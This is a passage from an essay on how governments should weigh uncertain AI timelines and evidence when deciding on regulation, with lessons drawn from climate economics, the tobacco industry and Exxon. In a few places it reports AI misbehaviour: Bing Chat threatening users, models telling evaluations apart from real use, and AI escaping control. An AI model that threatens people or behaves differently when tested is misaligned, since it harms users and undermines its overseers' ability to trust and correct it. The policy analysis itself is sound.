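Uncertainty should therefore push people in different directions depending on when they already expect advanced AI. Someone who thinks it is probably decades away should see a wide range as a reason to act sooner, because it makes an early arrival more likely than the central date implies. Someone whose median is 2028 should be less confident that a measure due in 2031 will come too late. When opponents of regulation cite both long timelines and deep uncertainty, the uncertainty partly weakens the case for waiting that they base on long timelines.

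Ord recommends giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone would warrant, because it would come when the world is least prepared. In terms of the rule, he expects *L* to be larger if AI arrives during the window that *p* describes. He directs this advice mainly at governments, academics and civil society. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and begun to bet on it.

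If one expert puts *p* at 5% and another puts it at 45%, a government that trusts them equally should use 25%, just as it would if both had said 25%. But the disagreement makes it more valuable to find out which expert is right, which raises *w*. Expert disagreement can therefore be a good reason to wait, if someone can settle it before the deadline.

### When the size of the loss is uncertain

Climate researchers have a more general argument that uncertainty strengthens the case for action, based on how damage grows with warming. Suppose damage equals the square of warming in degrees. If warming were certain to be 3°C, the damage would be 9 units. If it were equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C, the average warming would still be 3°C, but the average damage would be (1 + 25)/2, or 13, because the bad outcome adds more damage than the good one removes. This is an example of Jensen's inequality,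 which applies whenever damage is convex, meaning that each further degree does more harm than the last.

*Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) examined how uncertainty about the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide affects average damage. Holding the average estimate at 3°C and raising the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C increased the chance of more than 5°C of warming from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2°C also rose, from about 1% to over 42%. With damage equal to the square of warming, average damage still rose by 60%.

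Uncertainty also makes protection more expensive. If engineers knew that the sea would rise by exactly half a metre, they could keep the risk of flooding constant by raising sea walls half a metre. With a realistic margin of error around the same estimate, they would have to raise the walls by about a metre.

This result applies to AI only if the average stays the same as the spread increases and damage is convex. Economists largely agree that climate damage is convex, but there is no agreed damage curve for AI. The loss from missing a deadline looks more like a step, since it is large if AI arrives the day before the measure takes effect and smaller if AI arrives the day after. Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to a step, so widening the forecast could raise or lower the chance of missing the deadline. The climate result applies better to the severity of harm. If an AI accident twice as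 large does more than twice the damage, then uncertainty about its size is a further reason for precaution.

Weitzman takes the argument much further with what he calls the dismal theorem. Scientists must estimate the odds of extreme warming from a limited number of studies, none based on observing it. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, they don't know how wide it is, and allowing for that gives their forecast a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls off only slowly. The poorer people become, the more each remaining unit of consumption is worth to them. In Weitzman's model, that value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of having a little more to consume in the future grows without limit as the calculation includes worse and worse outcomes.

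Weitzman gets a finite answer to how much society should spend on preventing climate change by setting a floor on how far consumption can fall. He links that floor to the value people place on the survival of civilisation. In one of his examples, that value is 1,000 times current consumption per person, and people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. The result depends heavily on this value, which nobody knows how to measure.

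Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's theorem requires very strong assumptions. If a deadly asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, a society with the kind of preferences Weitzman assumes would pay even if the chance of impact were one in a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus thinks real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive.

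He also questions whether the tails are fat enough to produce the infinite result. From an Antarctic ice core, he derives an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule that result out. He then examines economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and finds that extreme ones were too rare to produce it unless people are much more averse to risk than economists usually observe. Neither test transfers to AI, which has no comparable physical record, and Weitzman could reply that past collapses reveal little about an unprecedented event. Weitzman had also anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that such limits remove the infinity but make the result depend on exactly where someone sets them.

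Nordhaus's most useful point for AI is that the dismal theorem does not include the effect of any policy. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their severity should not affect how much society spends on deflection. In the rule above, *a* would be zero, so the product would be zero however large the loss. Someone who argues for a measure by describing human extinction still has to show that the measure would make extinction less likely.

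An unlimited *L* is also a problem because any measure that might help then passes the test, however much it costs. Contradictory measures could both pass, such as halting AI development and racing to build safe AI before a rival builds a dangerous one. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about multiplying tiny probabilities by billions of lives is strongest here. Some planners instead use rules that need no probabilities, such as minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret.

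Nordhaus still calls for "careful attention" to extreme events, and his examples include "robotic enslavement" as well as earthquakes and financial meltdowns. In the published version of his article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he finds no universal rule for when cost–benefit analysis applies. For AI policy, cost–benefit analysis works best on measures whose costs and benefits are both bounded, such as incident reporting, and is least reliable for deciding whether to allow superintelligence.

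### Two models of AI adoption

Two economic models apply these ideas to AI and reach nearly opposite conclusions. Both are about how quickly an economy should adopt AI, so waiting in these models means using less of it, which a government might bring about by regulating early.

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society becomes more confident by waiting.

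In this analysis, adoption should start slowly and speed up later. The illustration starts with a 20% chance of a disaster, which, if it is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. Damage would be one to five times what a sector produces, and half the sectors that had adopted the new technology would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one would fall to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one.

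If the new technology grows at 3.8%, adoption should take longer still, almost 60 years. Counterintuitively, faster growth justifies slower adoption here because, in the model, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth makes the potential disaster larger. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, where a few years' delay makes little difference to them. The result holds only when the potential damage is large. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

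Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on this by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and keeping high-risk ones out until the technology has proved fairly safe. The government would need some idea in advance of which sectors are high-risk.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, accepts much of this but changes the assumption about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however much AI it uses, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans considers the alternative, that people discover harms only by using AI, and discover them faster the more they use it.

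In his two-period model, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. Adopting it loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3), so a planner who couldn't learn anything would not adopt it. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, so the planner can abandon it in the second period if it is and keep it if it isn't. This gives a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.54 if that period counts for 90% as much as the first. The planner should therefore adopt AI everywhere despite the expected first-period loss, because the expected net benefit over both periods is 0.34 (0.54 − 0.2).

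The result depends on the planner being able to abandon AI after finding it harmful. Otherwise, adopting it everywhere would lose 0.38 on average. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a mildly pessimistic one may adopt AI on a limited scale to find out more. The two models differ less here than in their headline results, since both can favour partial adoption when it can't be reversed.

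The better assumption about learning depends on the type of harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves in the world much as it did in the test, as with many drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm comes from how people respond. Generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder or help them by providing personal tuition, and a laboratory can't easily show which effect will be larger. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which gives Gans's position some support it lacked in 2024.

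Gans's argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because in his model society observes the damage, survives it and then decides whether to continue. He says he is mainly concerned with familiar harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he associates catastrophic risk with AGI, not with the AI that existed when he wrote. If the first clear sign of danger is an AI that people can no longer control, there may be no second period in which to use the lesson. Society also survives the disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and they acknowledge that the trade-off may be different when extinction is possible.

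In both models, damage grows with the use of AI across the economy, so a government can limit the damage by slowing adoption. Neither model covers AI that is dangerous before anyone adopts it. Slower adoption by banks and hospitals would do little to contain a superintelligence inside a single company's data centre. A government worried about that danger would have to ask how quickly companies should develop AI, and whether they can learn enough from weaker systems before building stronger ones.

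## How much evidence is enough to act

Weaker AI systems can only partly show how dangerous stronger ones will be, so governments have to decide how sure they need to be before they act. Courts face the same problem, and their standards of proof reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In most civil cases the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, so the court only asks which side is more likely to be right.

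### False alarms and missed dangers

A regulator can raise a false alarm by restricting something harmless, or miss a danger by failing to restrict something harmful. If the evidence stays the same, a lower standard of proof means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and reducing both requires better evidence.

Let *q* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger, counting only harm that the measure would have prevented. Acting has the lower expected cost when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *F*, which simplifies to

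*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the government should act when the danger is more likely than not. If a false alarm costs nine times as much as a missed danger, the threshold rises to 90%, and if it costs a ninth as much, the threshold falls to 10%. (The earlier rule compared adopting a measure now with adopting it later. This one asks whether the evidence justifies the measure at all.)

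The easier a law is to reverse, the less harm a false alarm does, and the less evidence the government needs before acting. Suppose a missed danger would do 20 units of harm and an unnecessary law does 1 unit a year. If the law would take ten years to repeal, a false alarm does 10 units of harm, and the government should act only if the danger is more than 33% likely. If a scheduled review would end the law after two years, a false alarm does 2 units of harm and the threshold falls to 9%.

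Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *q* for the worst AI risks. But as with the earlier rule, a rough range can be enough. If the probability of a danger is between 15% and 60%, the law with the review is justified, but whether the other law is justified remains undecided.

The evidence needed to act depends on the specific decision, so it makes little sense to ask how much would justify "regulating AI" in general. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) ties the threshold to how important the decision is and how lopsided its possible errors are. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that people who assess AI systems justify the evidence they require by how severe the possible errors are, whether they can be reversed, and what alternatives exist. It also recommends setting the standard before testing where feasible, which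 makes it harder for anyone who dislikes the result to demand more evidence afterwards.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental policymakers have argued over standards of proof for decades. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states should take a precautionary approach to protecting the environment, as far as their capabilities allow: "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..." The words "serious or irreversible" exclude minor harm that people can repair.

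Principle 15 rules out one excuse for delay, but it doesn't oblige a government to act. A government can still reject a measure because it costs too much or wouldn't work. The principle is about the environment, but if it were applied to AI, governments couldn't delay policy just because nobody can say when advanced AI will arrive. They could still argue that acting too early has serious downsides.

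Other declarations go further. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, traces the idea to the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand their potential harm. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, however small or reversible. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from the legal scholar Richard Stewart:

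| Version | Response to an activity that might cause substantial harm |
|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not prevent the government from regulating |
| Margin of safety | The government keeps the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm |
| Best available technology | The government requires the best available technology, unless supporters show that the activity poses no appreciable risk |
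| Prohibitory | The government bans the activity, unless supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk |

The Rio Declaration is close to the nonpreclusion version of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation. Sunstein finds weak versions like this "unobjectionable and important", because some people do demand certainty before they will accept any cost, and organised interests exploit that. He objects to the strong principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both create risks. Keeping a new drug off the market until someone proves it safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated, so the strong principle would forbid both selling the drug and withholding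 it. It would likewise forbid both releasing and withholding an AI model that might help someone make a weapon but might also help find a cure.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they tend to trust nature more than new technology. Governments are selective too. Europe took more precautions than the United States over hormones in beef, but fewer over mad cow disease.

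In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that placing the burden of proof on companies makes them research the risks of their products before anyone is hurt. He denies that the strong principle requires eliminating all risk or ignores trade-offs.

Much of this disagreement depends on what a company would have to prove, as Sunstein acknowledges. AI developers can't currently show that their most capable models pose no appreciable risk, since Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing has become harder. A law requiring such proof would amount to a ban, and Sunstein's objection would apply in full. A law requiring developers to investigate the risks and report their findings would achieve much of what Sachs wants without stopping anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, which raises the question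 of what those people would have to prove. If they had to prove catastrophe, they could never justify a restriction in time.

Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This works well if evidence accumulates regardless of what the government does. But AI companies hold much of the evidence about AI, so disclosure may have to come first.

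### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy multiplied in 2024, during the fight over California's SB 1047. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, observed that many of these calls came from critics of the bill who doubted that AI could be catastrophic. The implication was that lawmakers should not act on such risks until they knew more.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues, took a more moderate position. It said that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". It warned that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. The paper did not define "highly committal", but if the term means costly and hard to reverse, the demand for strong evidence follows from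 the threshold above, at least where the harm from waiting is limited.

They recommended preparing in the meantime. They expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and wanted an early warning system "as soon as possible", combining laboratory tests with reports of real-world misuse. They thought a registry of capable models might help, and they proposed a blueprint matching possible developments in AI to policy responses. People who disagreed about how likely a development was could still agree on what to do if it happened.

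*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes two main objections to calls to delay policy until there is more evidence. One is that the existing evidence is biased, so a policy that relies on it will neglect some risks. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler biases persist in the associations it makes.

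A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Several years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence about the risk, especially when each new model is more capable than the last.

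They also point to industry's role in research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, which the original version did not disclose. An October 2024 update said several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Readers should have had that information, but its absence doesn't show that the argument was wrong or insincere.

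*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for industry influence at a later stage, when evidence reaches regulators, by examining the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But a count of citations doesn't include what companies chose not to publish, so it doesn't address the Bing Chat complaint.

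The evidence may be biased in the other direction too. Some benefits of AI are as hard to measure as its subtler harms, and researchers who specialise in AI risk have their own reasons to emphasise it. Bias is therefore a better reason to collect more evidence than to assume that the danger is large.

Casper and colleagues also object that setting the standard of proof too high can prevent anyone from meeting it. If companies hold the evidence, and a government won't require them to disclose risks until it has strong evidence of them, the government may never get enough to act. Companies also have reasons not to create such evidence. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

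### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation.

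An invented example shows why both claims can be true. Suppose that banning a type of model would cause a loss of 50 if it was harmless, and that failing to ban it would cause a loss of 50 if it was dangerous. The threshold for a ban is then a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. If the chance is 30%, the government shouldn't ban it, and the expected loss from that decision is 15 (0.3 × 50).

Suppose a reporting rule would flag 60% of real dangers and 10% of harmless models. A flag would raise the probability of danger from 30% to 72%, which is enough to justify a ban. A government that banned only flagged models would have an expected loss of 9.5, with 6 from dangers that the reports missed and 3.5 from unnecessary bans. The reports are worth up to 5.5 to a government that doesn't yet have enough evidence to justify a ban.

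The value of reports to the government depends on whether they could change its decision. If the danger were initially only 1% likely, a flag in a report would raise that probability to about 6%, still far below the threshold for acting. The reports would then be worth nothing for this decision. "We need more evidence" is therefore a good argument for a reporting rule only if some possible report would lead the government to act differently.

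Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for process regulation. They include:

- a government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems;
- registration of frontier systems, even those that a company uses only internally;
- risk assessments by the developer and by an independent third party;
- documentation of security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures;
- monitoring after release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
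- a power for courts to compare a developer's documentation with that of its peers.

They describe all 15 objectives as process-based, but the boundary is less clear. Registration is process regulation if every developer that files the form can proceed, but it becomes a licence if an official can refuse. A mandatory risk assessment becomes substantive once it has a pass mark, and labelling AI-generated content changes the product itself. Lawmakers would have to judge each rule by what it lets officials do rather than by what its supporters call it.

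Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against their list in February 2025. The totals below count each objective once.

| Jurisdiction | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed, in full or part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
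| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The totals give equal weight to a research institute and a labelling rule, and they don't measure enforcement. They are also out of date, partly because California and other US states have since passed their own transparency laws. But they do show that, at the time, the only listed objective Canada, the UK and the United States had all achieved was setting up an institute to study AI. None of the three had adopted any of the listed duties on developers to document their systems or report on them. No jurisdiction had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

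### Burden and slippery slopes

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that their 15 objectives would burden developers by noting that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of requiring registration above a certain level of cost or computing power "practically negligible", since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork.

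That is persuasive for registration, but less so for the whole list. They give no estimate of what all 15 would cost together, and the commitments of three large companies are weak evidence of the burden on a small one. If the leading companies already do the work, a legal requirement would also produce less new evidence, although it would stop them from quietly abandoning the practice or publishing only flattering results.

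Regulators also have to justify the measures they propose. Commenters on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that third-party evaluation of AI lacked agreed standards and that evaluators struggled to get access to models. The final version recommends starting with a narrow definition of the events that companies must report, because a flood of reports could hide the important ones. It also acknowledges that mandatory disclosure may face First Amendment challenges. These difficulties are reasons to pursue some objectives before others, but they don't justify rejecting them all.

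The slippery-slope objection is that process rules will lead to substantive rules or legal liability. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that it would happen because the information produced by the process rules had persuaded policymakers. They think it would be "very precarious" to argue that a democratic society needs protection from such information.

This is a good answer to people who want to wait because evidence is lacking, since they say they are waiting until they know enough to decide. Persuading someone who would oppose substantive rules whatever the evidence showed would take a different argument.

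A government that starts by collecting evidence could also move toward stricter regulation for reasons other than what the evidence shows. The agency that collects the reports may press for wider powers. Some of the 15 objectives also affect developers directly. Casper and colleagues want documents that courts can examine, because fear of liability would make developers more careful. That may be a good policy, but it puts pressure on companies before any legislature has considered what the documents contain. A legislature that wanted only the evidence could adopt incident reporting and leave out the courtroom comparison.

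### How far the two sides have converged

In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published a second article, in *Science*. Bommasani explained its purpose in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), saying that policy should help produce evidence faster so that governments avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He recommended more transparency about how companies reduce risks, incentives for outside testing before release, and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. He also acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance, which is one of Casper and colleagues' main complaints.

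The California report, published a month earlier with Bommasani as a lead writer, cites both the *Science* article and Casper and colleagues in support of "evidence-generating policy". It counts simulations, theory and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm, which answers much of the worry about unprecedented risks. For example, it notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

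The two sides now largely agree on what to do while the evidence is thin. This is partly a change of emphasis, since the 2024 article already supported transparency and monitoring. At the time, Casper and colleagues complained that the article gave regulators no particular role in most of this and that its milestones were "unworkably vague". The later work is much more specific about what governments should do.

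The California report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but Casper and colleagues warn that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative. Casper and colleagues also want to require independent assessments, whereas Bommasani spoke of incentives for outside testing. They disagree, too, about how well the research community can police industry influence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that researchers use the conference to settle what they agree on. He cites Casper and colleagues on the industry's self-interest, but thinks conflict-of-interest procedures can manage it. Casper and colleagues had earlier cited the same conference as an example of industry's deep involvement in research.

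Both sides agree that a government should collect more evidence before imposing a costly rule, but neither has specified how much evidence would justify a substantive one. Two officials who accept this principle could still disagree about whether the government has collected enough.

### When gathering evidence becomes delay

Rules meant to gather evidence can also delay a decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should start with transparency laws and use what they learn to design stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this gradual approach "dangerously naive" because he also expected powerful AI within one or two years.

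Suppose a legislature passes a reporting law in early 2027. The law takes a year to come into force, officials collect reports for another year, and a binding rule then takes two years to pass and implement. The rule would take effect in early 2031. That is too late on Amodei's timeline and slightly after the 2030 median that Kokotajlo gave earlier in 2026, but almost two decades before the expert panel's median. Starting with transparency is a reasonable plan for someone who trusts the panel, but someone who expects powerful AI by 2028 would expect it to arrive before any binding rules under this plan.

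A government can shorten the sequence by doing some of the steps at the same time. It could draft the binding rule while the reports come in, or give a regulator conditional powers in the original law. Either would take more work than reporting alone, and some of that work might be wasted if the reports were reassuring. But the extra work is a small burden compared with an unnecessary binding rule, so preparing early requires less evidence than imposing the rule.

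A reporting law can lead to a decision or substitute for one, depending largely on whether officials settle in advance who will read the reports, when they will review them and what findings would change the policy. Several commenters on the draft California report made a similar point, asking how disclosure would lead to accountability.

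## Tobacco, climate change and how far the comparison with AI holds

People who never intend to act can also ask for more evidence. US cigarette companies did so for decades after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, and oil companies later made similar arguments about global warming. Critics of delay on AI often cite both histories, which show that an industry can exploit uncertainty for a long time. To show that this is happening with AI, critics would need more evidence than the fact that AI companies might profit from delay.

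### Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party creates or exaggerates in order to delay action. It can sound exactly like honest doubt, so what people say in public rarely settles which it is. Three other questions help more:

- What did the party know privately? If a company's own scientists treat a question as settled while its spokespeople call it open, the company is misleading the public.
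- Who paid, and did they admit it? Companies openly fund a lot of good research, so secret funding is much more suspicious.
- Did the party ever say what evidence would be enough? People who want an answer can usually describe a finding that would change their minds.

Private knowledge is the most revealing of these, but it usually emerges only through leaks or lawsuits. In 1994, an anonymous source sent internal documents from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson to the medical researcher Stanton Glantz, as Glantz (2026) recalls in *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality*. By then the industry had been disputing the science for forty years. The lack of similar documents from AI companies is therefore only weak evidence that they are being honest.

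Private documents can be hard to interpret too, because people can talk themselves into believing whatever protects their business. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in a collection of case studies on past hazards, cites Tee Guidotti's suggestion that companies lock themselves into defending harmful products out of "fear, denial and risk of loss".

Failing to specify a standard of evidence is a weaker sign of bad faith, since people on both sides of the AI debate have done it. All three questions are also about the person making the claim. Because a paid sceptic is sometimes right, the answers can't show whether the claim is true.

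### Tobacco

Two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and several studies in the early 1950s supported them. In December 1953, executives of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because they feared the government would restrict smoking in response. The executives decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

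John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, convinced tobacco executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which funded research to amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they ran campaigns to undermine that conclusion, as Bommasani and colleagues recount in the California report. By the 1960s the companies knew that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the chief executive of Brown & Williamson told Congress that it was not, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*. An executive at the same company wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product" and that it was the best way to compete with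 the facts in people's minds.

By the 1970s, the tobacco industry was secretly funding social scientists and others to generate controversy about the benefits of smoking and cast doubt on its costs, as *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes* describes.

No amount of evidence seemed to satisfy the tobacco companies. In 1964 a report by the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer. Twelve years later the companies were still denying that smoking caused any disease. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco and a member of its board, wrote in 1976 that the industry had "retreated behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'". Green added that governments and courts had never required such proof before acting, and that it would be disastrous if they started to.

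Green's essay, which Glantz quotes at length, also explains that the companies took this position because they wanted to be able to argue in court that their cigarettes had not made a particular person ill, and the safest way to do that was to deny that cigarettes made anyone ill. Green thought this confused public health policy, which requires evidence that smoking makes a disease more common, with awarding damages, which requires evidence that smoking caused a particular person's cancer. Studies of large groups can provide only the first kind of evidence, but the companies were demanding the second before they would accept public health measures.

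Tobacco regulation was slow and weak. From 1966, US law required cigarette packets to carry a single line warning that smoking might be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for that wording and against stronger versions, including a proposal in South Dakota for a skull and crossbones. The European Environment Agency estimates that governments took more than 40 years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to apply what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer.

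In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major cigarette companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public. A 1998 settlement with US states had already closed three of the industry's research bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that Kessler's ruling banned the companies from re-creating them. The case against the tobacco industry therefore rests on its own documents and a court's findings, which are much stronger evidence than a resemblance between arguments.

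Such delays probably had causes other than manufactured doubt. The European Environment Agency reviewed the history of other hazards, such as asbestos, and concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. (Its *Science for precautionary decision‑making* repeats this finding.) If that is also true of AI, governments could get better evidence in time and still fail to act on it.

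### Climate change

Exxon's scientists were accurately forecasting global warming by the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's scientists. They found 16 projections of global temperature, made between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with observed temperatures up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the gap between projected and actual warming was within the margin of error.

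Between 63% and 83% of the warming projections by Exxon's scientists were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. Their average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched independent projections from the same era. They also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years.

A projection with a wide margin of error passes this kind of test easily, so the percentages could overstate the accuracy of the company's projections. But Supran and colleagues also compared the projections' errors with those of a forecast of no temperature change. On that measure, where a perfect forecast scores 100%, the company's projections averaged 67–75%, about the same as academic and government models. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they had both advised on lawsuits over companies' climate claims. They took the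 internal documents from public archives, so other researchers can check their work.

Unlike the cigarette companies, Exxon did not keep all of its science secret, since its scientists published some of these projections in academic journals. According to Supran and colleagues, the company deceived the public by exaggerating the uncertainty, disparaging climate models and professing not to know when people would be able to detect human-caused warming.

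The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade group, did something similar in 1980, when it published a booklet that played down climate risks and promoted greater use of fossil fuels. Six months earlier, according to Bommasani and colleagues, an engineer had told the institute's internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

Other well-known appeals to uncertainty about the climate are harder to judge. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Readers can't tell from that sentence alone what Singer privately believed, who funded the work or what evidence he would have considered enough. He also objected only to drastic action, much as some researchers now object only to "highly committal" AI policy. But the uncertainty was a reason for more caution, because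 each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last.

A 2002 memo by the Republican pollster Frank Luntz is better evidence of a strategy. Luntz told the party that the scientific debate was closing but not yet closed, and advised it to make "the lack of scientific certainty" a primary issue because of the effect on voters. The memo doesn't show that every politician who used the argument knew it was misleading, and some may have believed it.

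### Uncertainty that nobody manufactured

Companies did not invent all of the uncertainty about climate change. The most important uncertainty among scientists was about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated it at between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but returned to the 1979 range in 2013. It did not narrow the range to 2.5–4°C until 2021, and its best estimate was 3°C, the same as in 1979.

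It therefore took 42 years to halve the range. Over that time the concentration of carbon dioxide rose by about 24%. Warming depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so this was equivalent to about 0.3 of a doubling (log₂ 1.24). If the concentration stayed at its 2021 level, the increase since 1979 would eventually cause between 0.5°C and 1.4°C of warming, according to the original range. A government that had waited for the narrower range before acting would have accepted that much warming.

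Over those decades, scientists did become much more confident that the planet was warming and that people were the cause, and the remedies became far cheaper. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did in about 2023, when Second Thoughts published the essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. This fall in price is the best climate argument for waiting, since a country that had tried to run on solar power in 1975 would have wasted a fortune. But prices fell because governments and companies spent decades paying for research and for early panels that were poor value at the time, so the example supports taking modest action early and postponing the most expensive measures.

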